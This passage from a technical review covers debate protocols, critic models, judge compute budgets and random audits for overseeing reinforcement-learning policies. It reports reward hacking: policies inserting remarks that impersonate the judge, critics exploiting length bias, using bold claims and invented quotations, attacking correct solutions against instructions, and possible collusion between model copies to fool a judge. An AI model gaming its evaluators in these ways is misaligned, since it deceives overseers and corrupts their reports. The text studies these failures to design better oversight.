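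Complexity theory gives a measure of how much the players add to the judge. Let H be a judge whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). Alone, H can answer only the questions it can solve in that time. If a player submits an answer, H can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. If an opponent can reply, the player wins by finding an answer that survives every reply. With more turns, Alice has a winning strategy on question q if

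there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … with H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, questions of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. The theorem assumes that the players have unlimited compute and play perfectly.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a frozen judge, trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of images. This comparison favors debate, because the judge had to choose between two digits instead of ten.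 When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won on only 74.4 percent.

The players chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, which is a heavy search. Even with the commitment, the liar still won on one image in nine, so the opponent made the judge's blind spots harder to exploit but did not remove them. Irving and his co-authors infer from the PSPACE theorem that there is a threshold of judge quality above which only the players' ability limits the result. A judge above that threshold would never have to grow, but they don't know whether people are above it.

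### Limiting the honest player's work

Under the 2018 theorem, the honest player may need exponentially more compute than any real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest player needs little more compute than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest player with unlimited compute.

In the paper's simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, the players' work grows in proportion to T × log T. The judge answers a constant number of questions, and its running time grows only with log T and the length of one question.

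Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of such a debate the judge has to read. For a circuit of s logic gates, Alice writes the value of each gate and Bob points to one. The judge reads log₂(s) bits for Bob's pointer and three more for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. That comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates and 33 for one of about a billion. The count can't go much lower, because any function that depends on all n bits of its input requires the judge to read at least log₂(n) bits. These bounds assume players with unlimited compute.

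Here the judge's work grows with the size of the task, not the number of rollouts. If the judge always checks a single step correctly, longer training therefore gives the policy nothing more to exploit, but that is a strong assumption. The 2023 protocols do allow for judgments that vary at random, as when three in four raters would call a study flawed. The judge then samples its opinion of the disputed step a number of times proportional to K², where K measures how far small shifts in the probabilities of individual judgments can move the final answer. This number doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but the protocol's constants put it at about 20 million even for K = 1. Constants in proofs are often far larger than necessary, so a practical version might need many fewer samples.

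Consistent errors by the judge are a bigger problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to a judge with blind spots. A dishonest player could put the error in a kind of step that the judge misreads, and the opponent would gain nothing by pointing it out. Debate therefore narrows the soundness problem to single steps but does not solve it. Single steps are simpler than whole answers, though, so developers may find it easier to train a reliable judge for them.

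### Arguments whose flaw neither player can find

The prime-counting game works because Bob can tell which half of a claim is wrong, but this isn't always possible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over whether a very large number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. Both players know from a fast test that it is not prime. Alice still claims that it is, splits the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. At least one of these assertions must be false, but to find it Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which had appeared in earlier experiments by Elizabeth Barnes.

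The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by making Alice write out the complete argument in steps a person could check. For a large change to a program, that would mean documenting why every part of the code works.

The prover-estimator protocol is meant to avoid both the obfuscation and the full write-up. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability without having to say where a flaw is. The prover then picks one subclaim, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it again. In every round, the prover gains or loses reward depending on whether the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent in the direction the prover named. The judge answers one small question at the end.

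Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the flaw is hidden among 100 subclaims, the estimator is off by only one point, so the prover gains almost no reward from hiding a flaw it can't find itself.

Their theorem guarantees that some estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a small average gain η, using a number of calls to the prover that grows as

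q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims per round, n the length of the question and d the number of rounds. The estimator's compute is thus tied to the prover's, but the factor can be large. The part that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims and about 164,000 for five.

An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ. For example, ρ is 4 when a claim depends on the majority of a set of studies and two thirds of them support it. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three rounds. Honest and dishonest provers can be told apart only if η is smaller than that. The protocol takes fewer calls than a full write-up only when ρ is much smaller than q. A proof whose q steps must all hold has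 ρ = q, so the method suits accumulated evidence better than strict proofs. True claims with only unstable arguments lose. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

### Early work on critics

None of these theorems shows that a real model can convey its knowledge to a judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries of short texts. People found a deliberately planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 percent of the time without them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but the models' ability to criticize improved faster than the difficulty increased.

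The researchers also measured whether models expressed every flaw they could detect. They compared the quality of a model's average answer with the quality of the better of two answers, chosen either by the model's own score (discrimination) or by critique. For critique, the model criticized each answer and people rated how serious the flaw was. On summaries, choosing by score worked better than choosing by critique, by about the same amount for models of every size. Larger models therefore still seemed to detect flaws that they didn't express. On four artificial tasks, the better method varied. The experiments didn't use reinforcement learning to train any model against people's verdicts, so the results don't show how critiques hold up under optimization pressure.

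In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a small judge and training a larger policy on grade-school math problems. The policy earned reward for convincing the judge, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. In each round, the judge trained on solutions from earlier rounds, labeled using the answer key. Over the rounds, the judge became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions. The helpful policy ended up less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The judge stayed small, but its training and the policy's reward both relied on the answer key, so this experiment tests a judge retrained with reliable labels.

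### Debate against a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of a small judge. The Google DeepMind researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge alone solved about 67 percent of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers used reference answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

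In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. In the debate protocol, the same policy, under a different prompt, also wrote a critique of the solution for the judge to read. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. Both roles could reason at length in private, but critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words.

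The baseline reward rose throughout training, while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 percent. Over the run, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, so the policy had in effect reduced the judge's compute despite the use of eight votes.

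| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Held |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, about 45 percent of the 4.7 points separating the baseline from training on the answer key. A rough calculation from the reported intervals puts that share anywhere between 15 and 75 percent, and training on the answer key was run only once. The comparison also uses peak accuracies, and a developer without labels couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked. The critic's advantage was larger late in training because the baseline had fallen well below its peak.

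Part of the stability may be delay, because the policy optimized against the judge more slowly. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A baseline at the same learning rate would help show how much of the stability came from slower training. There is some evidence that the game had settled, since neither role was clearly improving after about 40 percent of the run when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training.

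They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. With the reply, the policy trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained against the normal judge with a critique alone. Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no benefit from the reply. This suggests that more work by the solver and critic can replace some of the judge's thinking, at least within this range.

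### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic is another policy searching for the judge's mistakes. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Accuracy also collapsed in those runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the paper, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Even with the limit, critics used capital letters and bold type and declared flaws irrefutable. With the weakened judge, they invented quotations. One of their prompts told them to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward taught them to attack them anyway.

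Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little, since developers would deploy only the solver, and a critic who attacks everything forces the solver to write solutions that withstand attack. This works as long as the reward still favors correct answers, meaning that a correct solution beats a dishonest critique more often than a wrong solution does. The word limit kept this true, but it also leaves the critic little room to explain a subtle error. The theorems also need both players to try to win, and two copies of one model could in principle collude to fool the judge, although nobody reported this here.

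In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it learned slowly when its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar difference between detecting flaws and explaining them. The policy's growing knowledge helps a small judge only to the extent that the judge can recognize a good objection.

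Other 2026 results are mixed, according to the paper's review. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, solutions became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with false objections. Kenton and co-authors attribute the difference to easier problems, most of which the starting policy could already solve. Elasky and others found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In the Google DeepMind runs, a critic that did not learn along with the solver did no better than having no critic.

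### Counting the players' compute

Debate keeps the judge small by moving work to the players. If a critique, including its private reasoning, takes as much compute as a solution, the critic at least doubles the generation compute for each solution the judge scores. Training the critic adds more. With each batch split evenly between the two roles, each solution that trains the solver comes with about two critiques, one to help the judge score the solution and one to train the critic. The policy then uses about three times as much generation compute as the solution alone would take, and the judge reads two debates instead of one solution. The lower learning rate may also require more training steps.

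The judge's own budget can stay fixed while the policy becomes ten times as large, but each critique then takes about ten times the compute, because the critic is a copy of the policy. If the judge budget includes the critic, it grows in proportion to the policy. Its share of the run stays roughly constant, because the compute needed to write solutions grows at the same rate. This arrangement doesn't require the budget to grow with the number of rollouts, as long as the judge can still tell good objections from bad ones.

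Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimization to find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to the process. They say debate can be that addition, and their results support this for one policy size and one training length.

### Testing whether a small judge holds

To show that a small judge can supervise stronger players, researchers would have to freeze one judge and train policies of several sizes against it, each with its own critic, on tasks with hidden answers. The sizes should span at least a hundredfold range of compute, and the runs should continue long after the judge-only baseline has peaked. If debate works as its proponents hope, larger players should not make the judge's verdicts deteriorate in fewer rollouts. The coefficient on the policy's skill would then be close to zero in the formula proposed for separating a judge's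 accuracy from its lead over the policy.

A stronger solver may get wrong answers accepted, and a stronger critic may get correct ones rejected, so the researchers should count both kinds of error. They should also use the same word limit for every model size. If larger critics needed ever tighter limits to keep the game balanced, the judge would be getting weaker relative to them even if its accuracy stayed the same.

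A further comparison would remove the critic and give its compute to the judge, either as extra reasoning or as a larger model. If that worked equally well, debate would have no compute advantage over a larger judge. The tasks should include answers too long for the judge to check unaided, since the theorems predict the largest reductions in judge compute there. In the math experiments, the judge could already solve two thirds of the problems, and it had to decide whether the final answer was right, so finding one bad step was not always enough. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest extending the work to tasks without exact answers, using a stronger language model's judgments as ground truth, though hidden tests would be safer wherever they exist.

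## What judging costs in large training runs

Debate shifts work from the judge to the policy, but most developers use a small judge instead. Whether a larger judge is practical depends on how much of a training run judging already takes up. That share varies with whether it is measured in arithmetic operations, GPU-hours or waiting time.

### A ledger for one rollout

A language model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, so the policy's compute and the judge's can be compared directly. Suppose both models have 8 billion parameters, the prompt has 200 tokens, the answer 500 and the judge's instructions 300. The judge thinks for about 1,000 tokens, as the high-effort judge of Liu and colleagues did.

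| Item | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| The policy reads the prompt and writes the answer | 700 |
| The policy learns from them (three forward passes' worth) | 2,100 |
| The judge reads its instructions, the prompt and the answer | 1,000 |
| The judge thinks and gives a verdict | 1,000 |
| Each further vote | 1,000 |

Under these assumptions, judging takes 26 percent of the arithmetic if the judge doesn't think, 42 percent if it thinks, and 68 percent if it thinks and votes five times. A thinking judge with ten times as many parameters would take 88 percent with a single vote.

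This accounting leaves out memory, tools and time. A judge model's weights occupy GPU memory even when it is idle, and a judge that runs code or opens a browser also needs machines for that. Models process input much faster than they generate output, because they can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time. If a run waits for every score before each update, the slowest judgment delays the whole run.

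### What published runs report

Liu and colleagues note that a reasoning judge can take at least as much compute as the policy, because it has to grade every rollout. They used four nodes of eight A100 GPUs for the policy and another four for the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. The policy and the judge therefore each used about 3,840 GPU-hours, and each step took about six minutes. Each verdict took about 11 GPU-seconds if the batch size counts answers, or about 1.4 if it counts prompts.

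Training the judge took less compute. By the researchers' timings, training it to imitate the gold judge's reasoning took 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning that followed took 640 to 1,280. Still, these compute requirements limited the experiments. The researchers trained non-reasoning judges of up to 14 billion parameters, but reasoning judges of only up to 8 billion.

Three smaller projects compared a run using a large judge with one using lighter scoring. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) added gpt-oss-120b as a judge in training a search agent. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) compared a 72-billion-parameter judge with a small model that measures an answer's similarity to a reference. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system that learns to ask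 useful questions when checking claims, replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight judges of 400 million parameters each.

| Task | GPU-hours with the large judge | GPU-hours with lighter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| Thai legal questions | 264 | 104 |
| Claim checking | 240 | 48 |

The search-agent paper reports a 33 percent increase, but that counts only running time. With the judge's GPU included, GPU-hours rise by 66 percent. About half of that increase comes from the judge's GPU, and the rest comes from the four training GPUs running longer. In the Thai project, the judge's GPU accounts for 132 of the 160 extra GPU-hours. GPU-hours can overstate how much arithmetic judging takes, because a GPU reserved for a judge counts in full even if it is idle while the policy learns.

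A judge can also need less arithmetic than its size suggests. The model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and fits on a single H100 GPU, but it uses only 5.1 billion of those parameters for any one token. A judge of this kind needs roughly as much arithmetic as a small model, though it still needs the memory of a large one.

These runs used at most 64 GPUs, so judging's share of compute may be quite different at frontier developers. Some published totals also omit the judge's compute. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports 11,300 GPU-hours, but that covers only policy training. The judges ran separately, partly through commercial services.

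### When verdicts arrive too slowly

Judge throughput sometimes limits how fast a run can train. *RubricEM* (2026) describes a run that began on four nodes and continued on two after a week because the judge service could not keep up, so extra policy GPUs would have sat idle. Each batch needed 32 calls to write grading criteria and 256 to score rollouts. At one batch per step, that is about 400,000 calls over 1,400 steps.

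Requests also arrive in bursts. *CogEvol* (2026) trains a model to write web pages, and every step sends 64 scoring requests at once, each of which can trigger up to four judge calls. The developers need enough judge capacity for the burst, and much of it may sit idle between bursts.

Better scheduling can shorten the time training waits for a judge without reducing the judge's work. *SeekJudge* (2026) presents a judge for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Such an agent's GPUs are idle while the computer carries out an action, so the judge runs its early stages in those gaps and leaves only the last stage for the end of the rollout.

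Other savings come from avoiding repetition. *RubricEM* estimates that scoring all the stages of a long rollout in one call cuts the judge's service charges by 60 to 70 percent, compared with sending the rollout again for each criterion. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the training judge handles three criteria per call, returns verdicts without explanations and caches the part of the prompt that every call shares. The reference judge takes one criterion at a time and explains each verdict, so some of the training judge's savings come from reduced scrutiny.

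### Judges that use a browser

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team judges websites. The team wanted a judge that tries out a page as a user would, but rejected a fully autonomous agent, which would look at the screen before choosing each action, because it takes too much compute and its errors accumulate. Instead, a model writes the whole list of clicks and keystrokes in one pass, a program carries them out in a real browser, and a judge scores frames from the recording together with the source code.

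This replaces a long series of model calls with a few, and it gives the judge information that reading the code would not. Policies trained against judges that saw only code and fixed screenshots learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. With the interactive judge, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The plan cannot react to what happens on the page, though, so the judge may never reach a fault that appears only after an unexpected result.

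### Comparing answers in pairs

When a judge compares every pair of rollouts in a group, judge compute per rollout grows with the size of the group. Scoring eight rollouts separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer it reads first. That is 3.5 or 7 comparisons per rollout, and each requires reading two answers.

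Liu and colleagues report that training with pairwise judges took about six times as long on the same hardware, which kept them from running larger experiments. Going from 8 to 16 rollouts would raise the number of pairs from 28 to 120, or from 3.5 to 7.5 per rollout. This growth comes from the scoring method, not from exploitation. Developers can avoid it by comparing each rollout with one fixed reference answer, which takes one comparison per rollout.

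### Why judge budgets stay small

Waiting time and modest gains on ordinary tests are both reasons to limit judge compute. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge on a set of benchmarks, where it scored 67.9 with one vote, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Going from eight votes to 32 quadruples the text the judge writes and adds only 0.4 points to its score. The fast mode of the judge *FairJudge* (2026) runs 12 to 13 times as fast as its full mode with only a marginal loss in quality. *DecomposeRL* lost half a point of accuracy on its main tests, and about one point on each of two others, when it used a fifth of the GPU-hours.

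Developers who see such numbers will reasonably choose the smaller budget. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the reward-hacking judges that don't reason return a single number from 0 to 10 and are limited to 16 tokens. But standard benchmarks mostly measure errors on ordinary answers, and the earlier experiments showed that those errors poorly predict what a policy will find by searching.

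Some judges become much more accurate when they can think longer. Venkatkrishna and colleagues calculated the cost of training judges to pick the correct program from a short list, assuming an H200 GPU costs $10.60 per hour. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, raising the limit on thinking from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens raised the cost of a training step from $8.56 to $36.99 and the share of correct picks from 62.7 to 80.5 percent. For a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the cost rose more than sixfold, but accuracy rose only from 37.8 to 44.4 percent.

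Developers spend the compute to train a judge only once. *REAL* (2026), a method for training judges by reinforcement learning, used 100 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter judge and 500 to train one with 32 billion. A judge that has learned to think at length does so on every rollout, and over a long run this uses far more compute than training the judge did.

### More samples or more checking

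Compute used for judging could go to the policy instead. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal et al., 2025) compared the two uses when a finished model answers math problems. One method samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. The other has a judge write several checks of each solution and picks the solution with the best average verdict. A check could be twice as long as a solution, so if one solution takes one unit of compute, S solutions with V checks each take S × (1 + 2V) units. With 32 checks, each solution takes 65 units instead of one.

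Singhi and colleagues found that, at small budgets, choosing the most common answer worked better than using a judge once they counted the compute used to check solutions. The judge needed only a quarter as many solutions to match the most common answer, but eight times as much total compute, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8 percent. It did better on harder problems, almost doubling the success rate on a set of competition problems, though with 256 times the compute.

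Singhi and colleagues then looked for the best split of a compute budget C between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so they conclude that the number of solutions should grow faster. With a hundred times the compute, the best split has about 14 times as many solutions and six times as many checks of each one. Nearly all of the compute then goes to checking, since eight checks per solution already take 16 of every 17 units.

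The best number of checks per answer grows as n^0.68, where n is the number of answers. If that carried over to training, ten times as many rollouts would need about five times as much judging per rollout, and a judge that had used half of a run's compute would use 83 percent. It may not carry over, because the answers came from a policy that was not learning, and the fit describes the most efficient split of compute between answers and checks, not the smallest budget that avoids exploitation.

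The advantage of sampling doesn't carry over easily either. The most common answer is a useful signal for math problems because many independent attempts reach the same short answer, but essays have no single answer to converge on. During training, extra rollouts can make up for a judge's random errors, but they also give the policy more chances to find errors the judge makes consistently.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

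Developers can spend more compute judging some answers while barely raising the average per answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a fast reward model for most comparisons and a large reasoning model for the rest. The reasoning model can be much more accurate. On a difficult benchmark where guessing gets 50 percent, a leading fast reward model got 46.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 78.9 percent.

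The fast model compares two answers in a single pass and outputs a score and an uncertainty value. The uncertainty is close to 1 when the pair resembles the training data and grows as the pair becomes less familiar. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, a router sends the pair to the reasoning model. If the reasoning model uses 50 times the compute of the fast model and judges a tenth of the pairs, the average pair takes as much compute as six fast verdicts, instead of 50 if the reasoning model judged every pair. With the same number of reasoning-model verdicts, routing by uncertainty gave more accurate preferences than routing random pairs, and training on those preferences produced better policies.

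Training may erode that advantage. When an exploit makes the fast model uncertain, the router sends it to the strong judge, which usually rejects it, so the policy learns to avoid it. Exploits that the fast model confidently accepts never reach the strong judge, so these are the ones that will survive, and the system is no better against them than the fast model alone. Xu and colleagues measure distance from the training data, which gives some protection against strange text but less against a fluent answer with a subtle fault.

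### Checking the task instead of the answer

Checking a task takes the same amount of compute however many rollouts the task later receives. The Qwen Team's filter for software tasks, described earlier, uses a lot of compute by the standards of this section. In each vote, an agent explores the project for 24 to 37 turns on average, and the team took three or five votes per task, for a total of roughly 70 to 120 turns. If the task then receives 100 rollouts, the filter adds about one turn per rollout.

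The team's evaluation of the filter also shows that extra information can improve results more than extra votes, while using fewer turns. F1 scores, which combine missed faults and false alarms, were 75.0 with three votes and 78.4 with five when the filter judged whether the tests matched the instructions. Three votes with worked examples and the original fix scored 81.2 and took about a third fewer turns than five votes. The extra material lowered the score from 93.8 to 90.8 on the easier question of whether the instructions were clear.

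Lyu and colleagues' exposure test is another one-time check, this one of the judge. It took about 12 of the project's 242 GPU-hours, on a less powerful GPU than the training runs used. Neither kind of check can catch a shortcut that the policy learns later.

### Random audits

Random audits can reach those shortcuts, because the policy cannot know which answers developers will examine. Suppose an honest attempt earns r on average and an exploit earns 1 from the ordinary judge. Developers audit a fraction q of all answers at random with a much deeper check. If the audit finds an exploit, the answer earns −P instead of 1. An exploit then earns on average

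(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−P) = 1 − q(1 + P)

This is less than r when

q > (1 − r) / (1 + P)

With r = 0.6 and P = 4, the audit rate has to exceed 0.4/5, or 8 percent. If developers withheld the reward but added no penalty, they would have to audit more than 40 percent of answers. At the 8 percent rate, an audit that took as much compute as 50 ordinary verdicts would add the equivalent of four verdicts per answer on average. The required rate does not depend on the number of rollouts, so the same rate works for short and long runs.

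The condition compares average rewards, but GRPO changes the comparison by rescaling rewards within each group. Suppose a group of eight contains one exploit, and each of the seven honest answers earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The exploit receives an average weight of about +0.75 if it escapes the audit and about −2.55 if it is caught, when P is 4. Its average weight is therefore zero at an audit rate of 23 percent, almost three times the rate in the simple condition.

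A harsher penalty hardly helps, because no answer in a group of eight can have a weight below −√7, or about −2.65, however low its reward. The required audit rate therefore never falls below 22 percent. On problems that the policy almost never solves honestly, an exploit receives a weight of +2.65 if it goes undetected and −2.65 if it is caught, so developers would have to audit half of all answers. They can avoid this by applying the penalty after the rescaling, so that its size matters again.

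Deep audits also have to be automatic. Auditing 8 percent of a run with 1.2 million rollouts means 96,000 audits, which would take a person 8,000 hours at five minutes each. Auditing one answer in a thousand would take about 100 hours, but the penalty would have to be about 400 times the reward, so one false accusation would outweigh the rewards from hundreds of honest successes.

### When the audit shares the blind spot

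The 8 percent figure assumes that an audit always recognizes an exploit. If it does so with probability d, the condition becomes

q > (1 − r) / (d(1 + P))

With the same r and P, developers have to audit 16 percent of answers if d is one half. If d is below 0.08, even auditing every answer is not enough. If the deep judge always accepts the trick, d is zero and audits have no effect.

The average value of d is misleading for the same reason as a judge's average accuracy. Suppose the ordinary judge has ten blind spots and the auditor recognizes nine of them. The average d is then 0.9, and an audit rate of 9 percent looks sufficient. During training, audits remove the reward for exploiting those nine, and the policy moves to the tenth, for which d is zero.

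Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this danger is real when both judges are language models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave high scores to self-praising refusals, so it would have approved them if it had been used to audit the small reasoning judges. A useful auditor needs a different source of evidence, such as hidden tests or a rerun of the agent's work. Such an audit may take less compute than a long verdict from a larger model.

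The Qwen Team's monitoring loop, described earlier, is close to an audit of this kind, but its reviewing agent prioritizes rollouts that passed the tests or set off the monitor. This helps it find known kinds of shortcut faster. Also reviewing a random share of rollouts would help catch shortcuts that neither signal points to.

### Whether a constant share is enough

If judging took the same share of every run, that would not by itself show that developers increase the judge's compute as fast as they need to, because what a constant share gives the judge depends on how the run grows.

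Suppose a training run grows a hundredfold and the judge keeps a constant share of its compute. If all the growth comes from extra rollouts, the judge's compute per answer stays the same. If the policy is ten times as large and there are ten times as many rollouts, the judge gets ten times the compute per answer. Under the polynomial law with a = 1, that just offsets the tenfold increase in search. If a is about 0.2, as earlier results roughly suggest, the judge would need 100,000 times its original compute per answer. If each added unit of compute instead halves the error rate, a few more units are enough. Longer answers also raise the judge's compute per answer, but reading them uses much of the increase.

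Developers can also raise the judge's share of compute, up to a point. A judge that takes 10 percent of a run's compute could take 90 percent if developers accepted a run that used nine times as much compute, and the judge would then have 81 times as much compute per answer. With a = 1, this would offset 81 times as many rollouts. With a = 0.2, it would offset only about 2.4 times as many, so a developer who planned to train ten times as long would need a judge with better information or more frequent updates.
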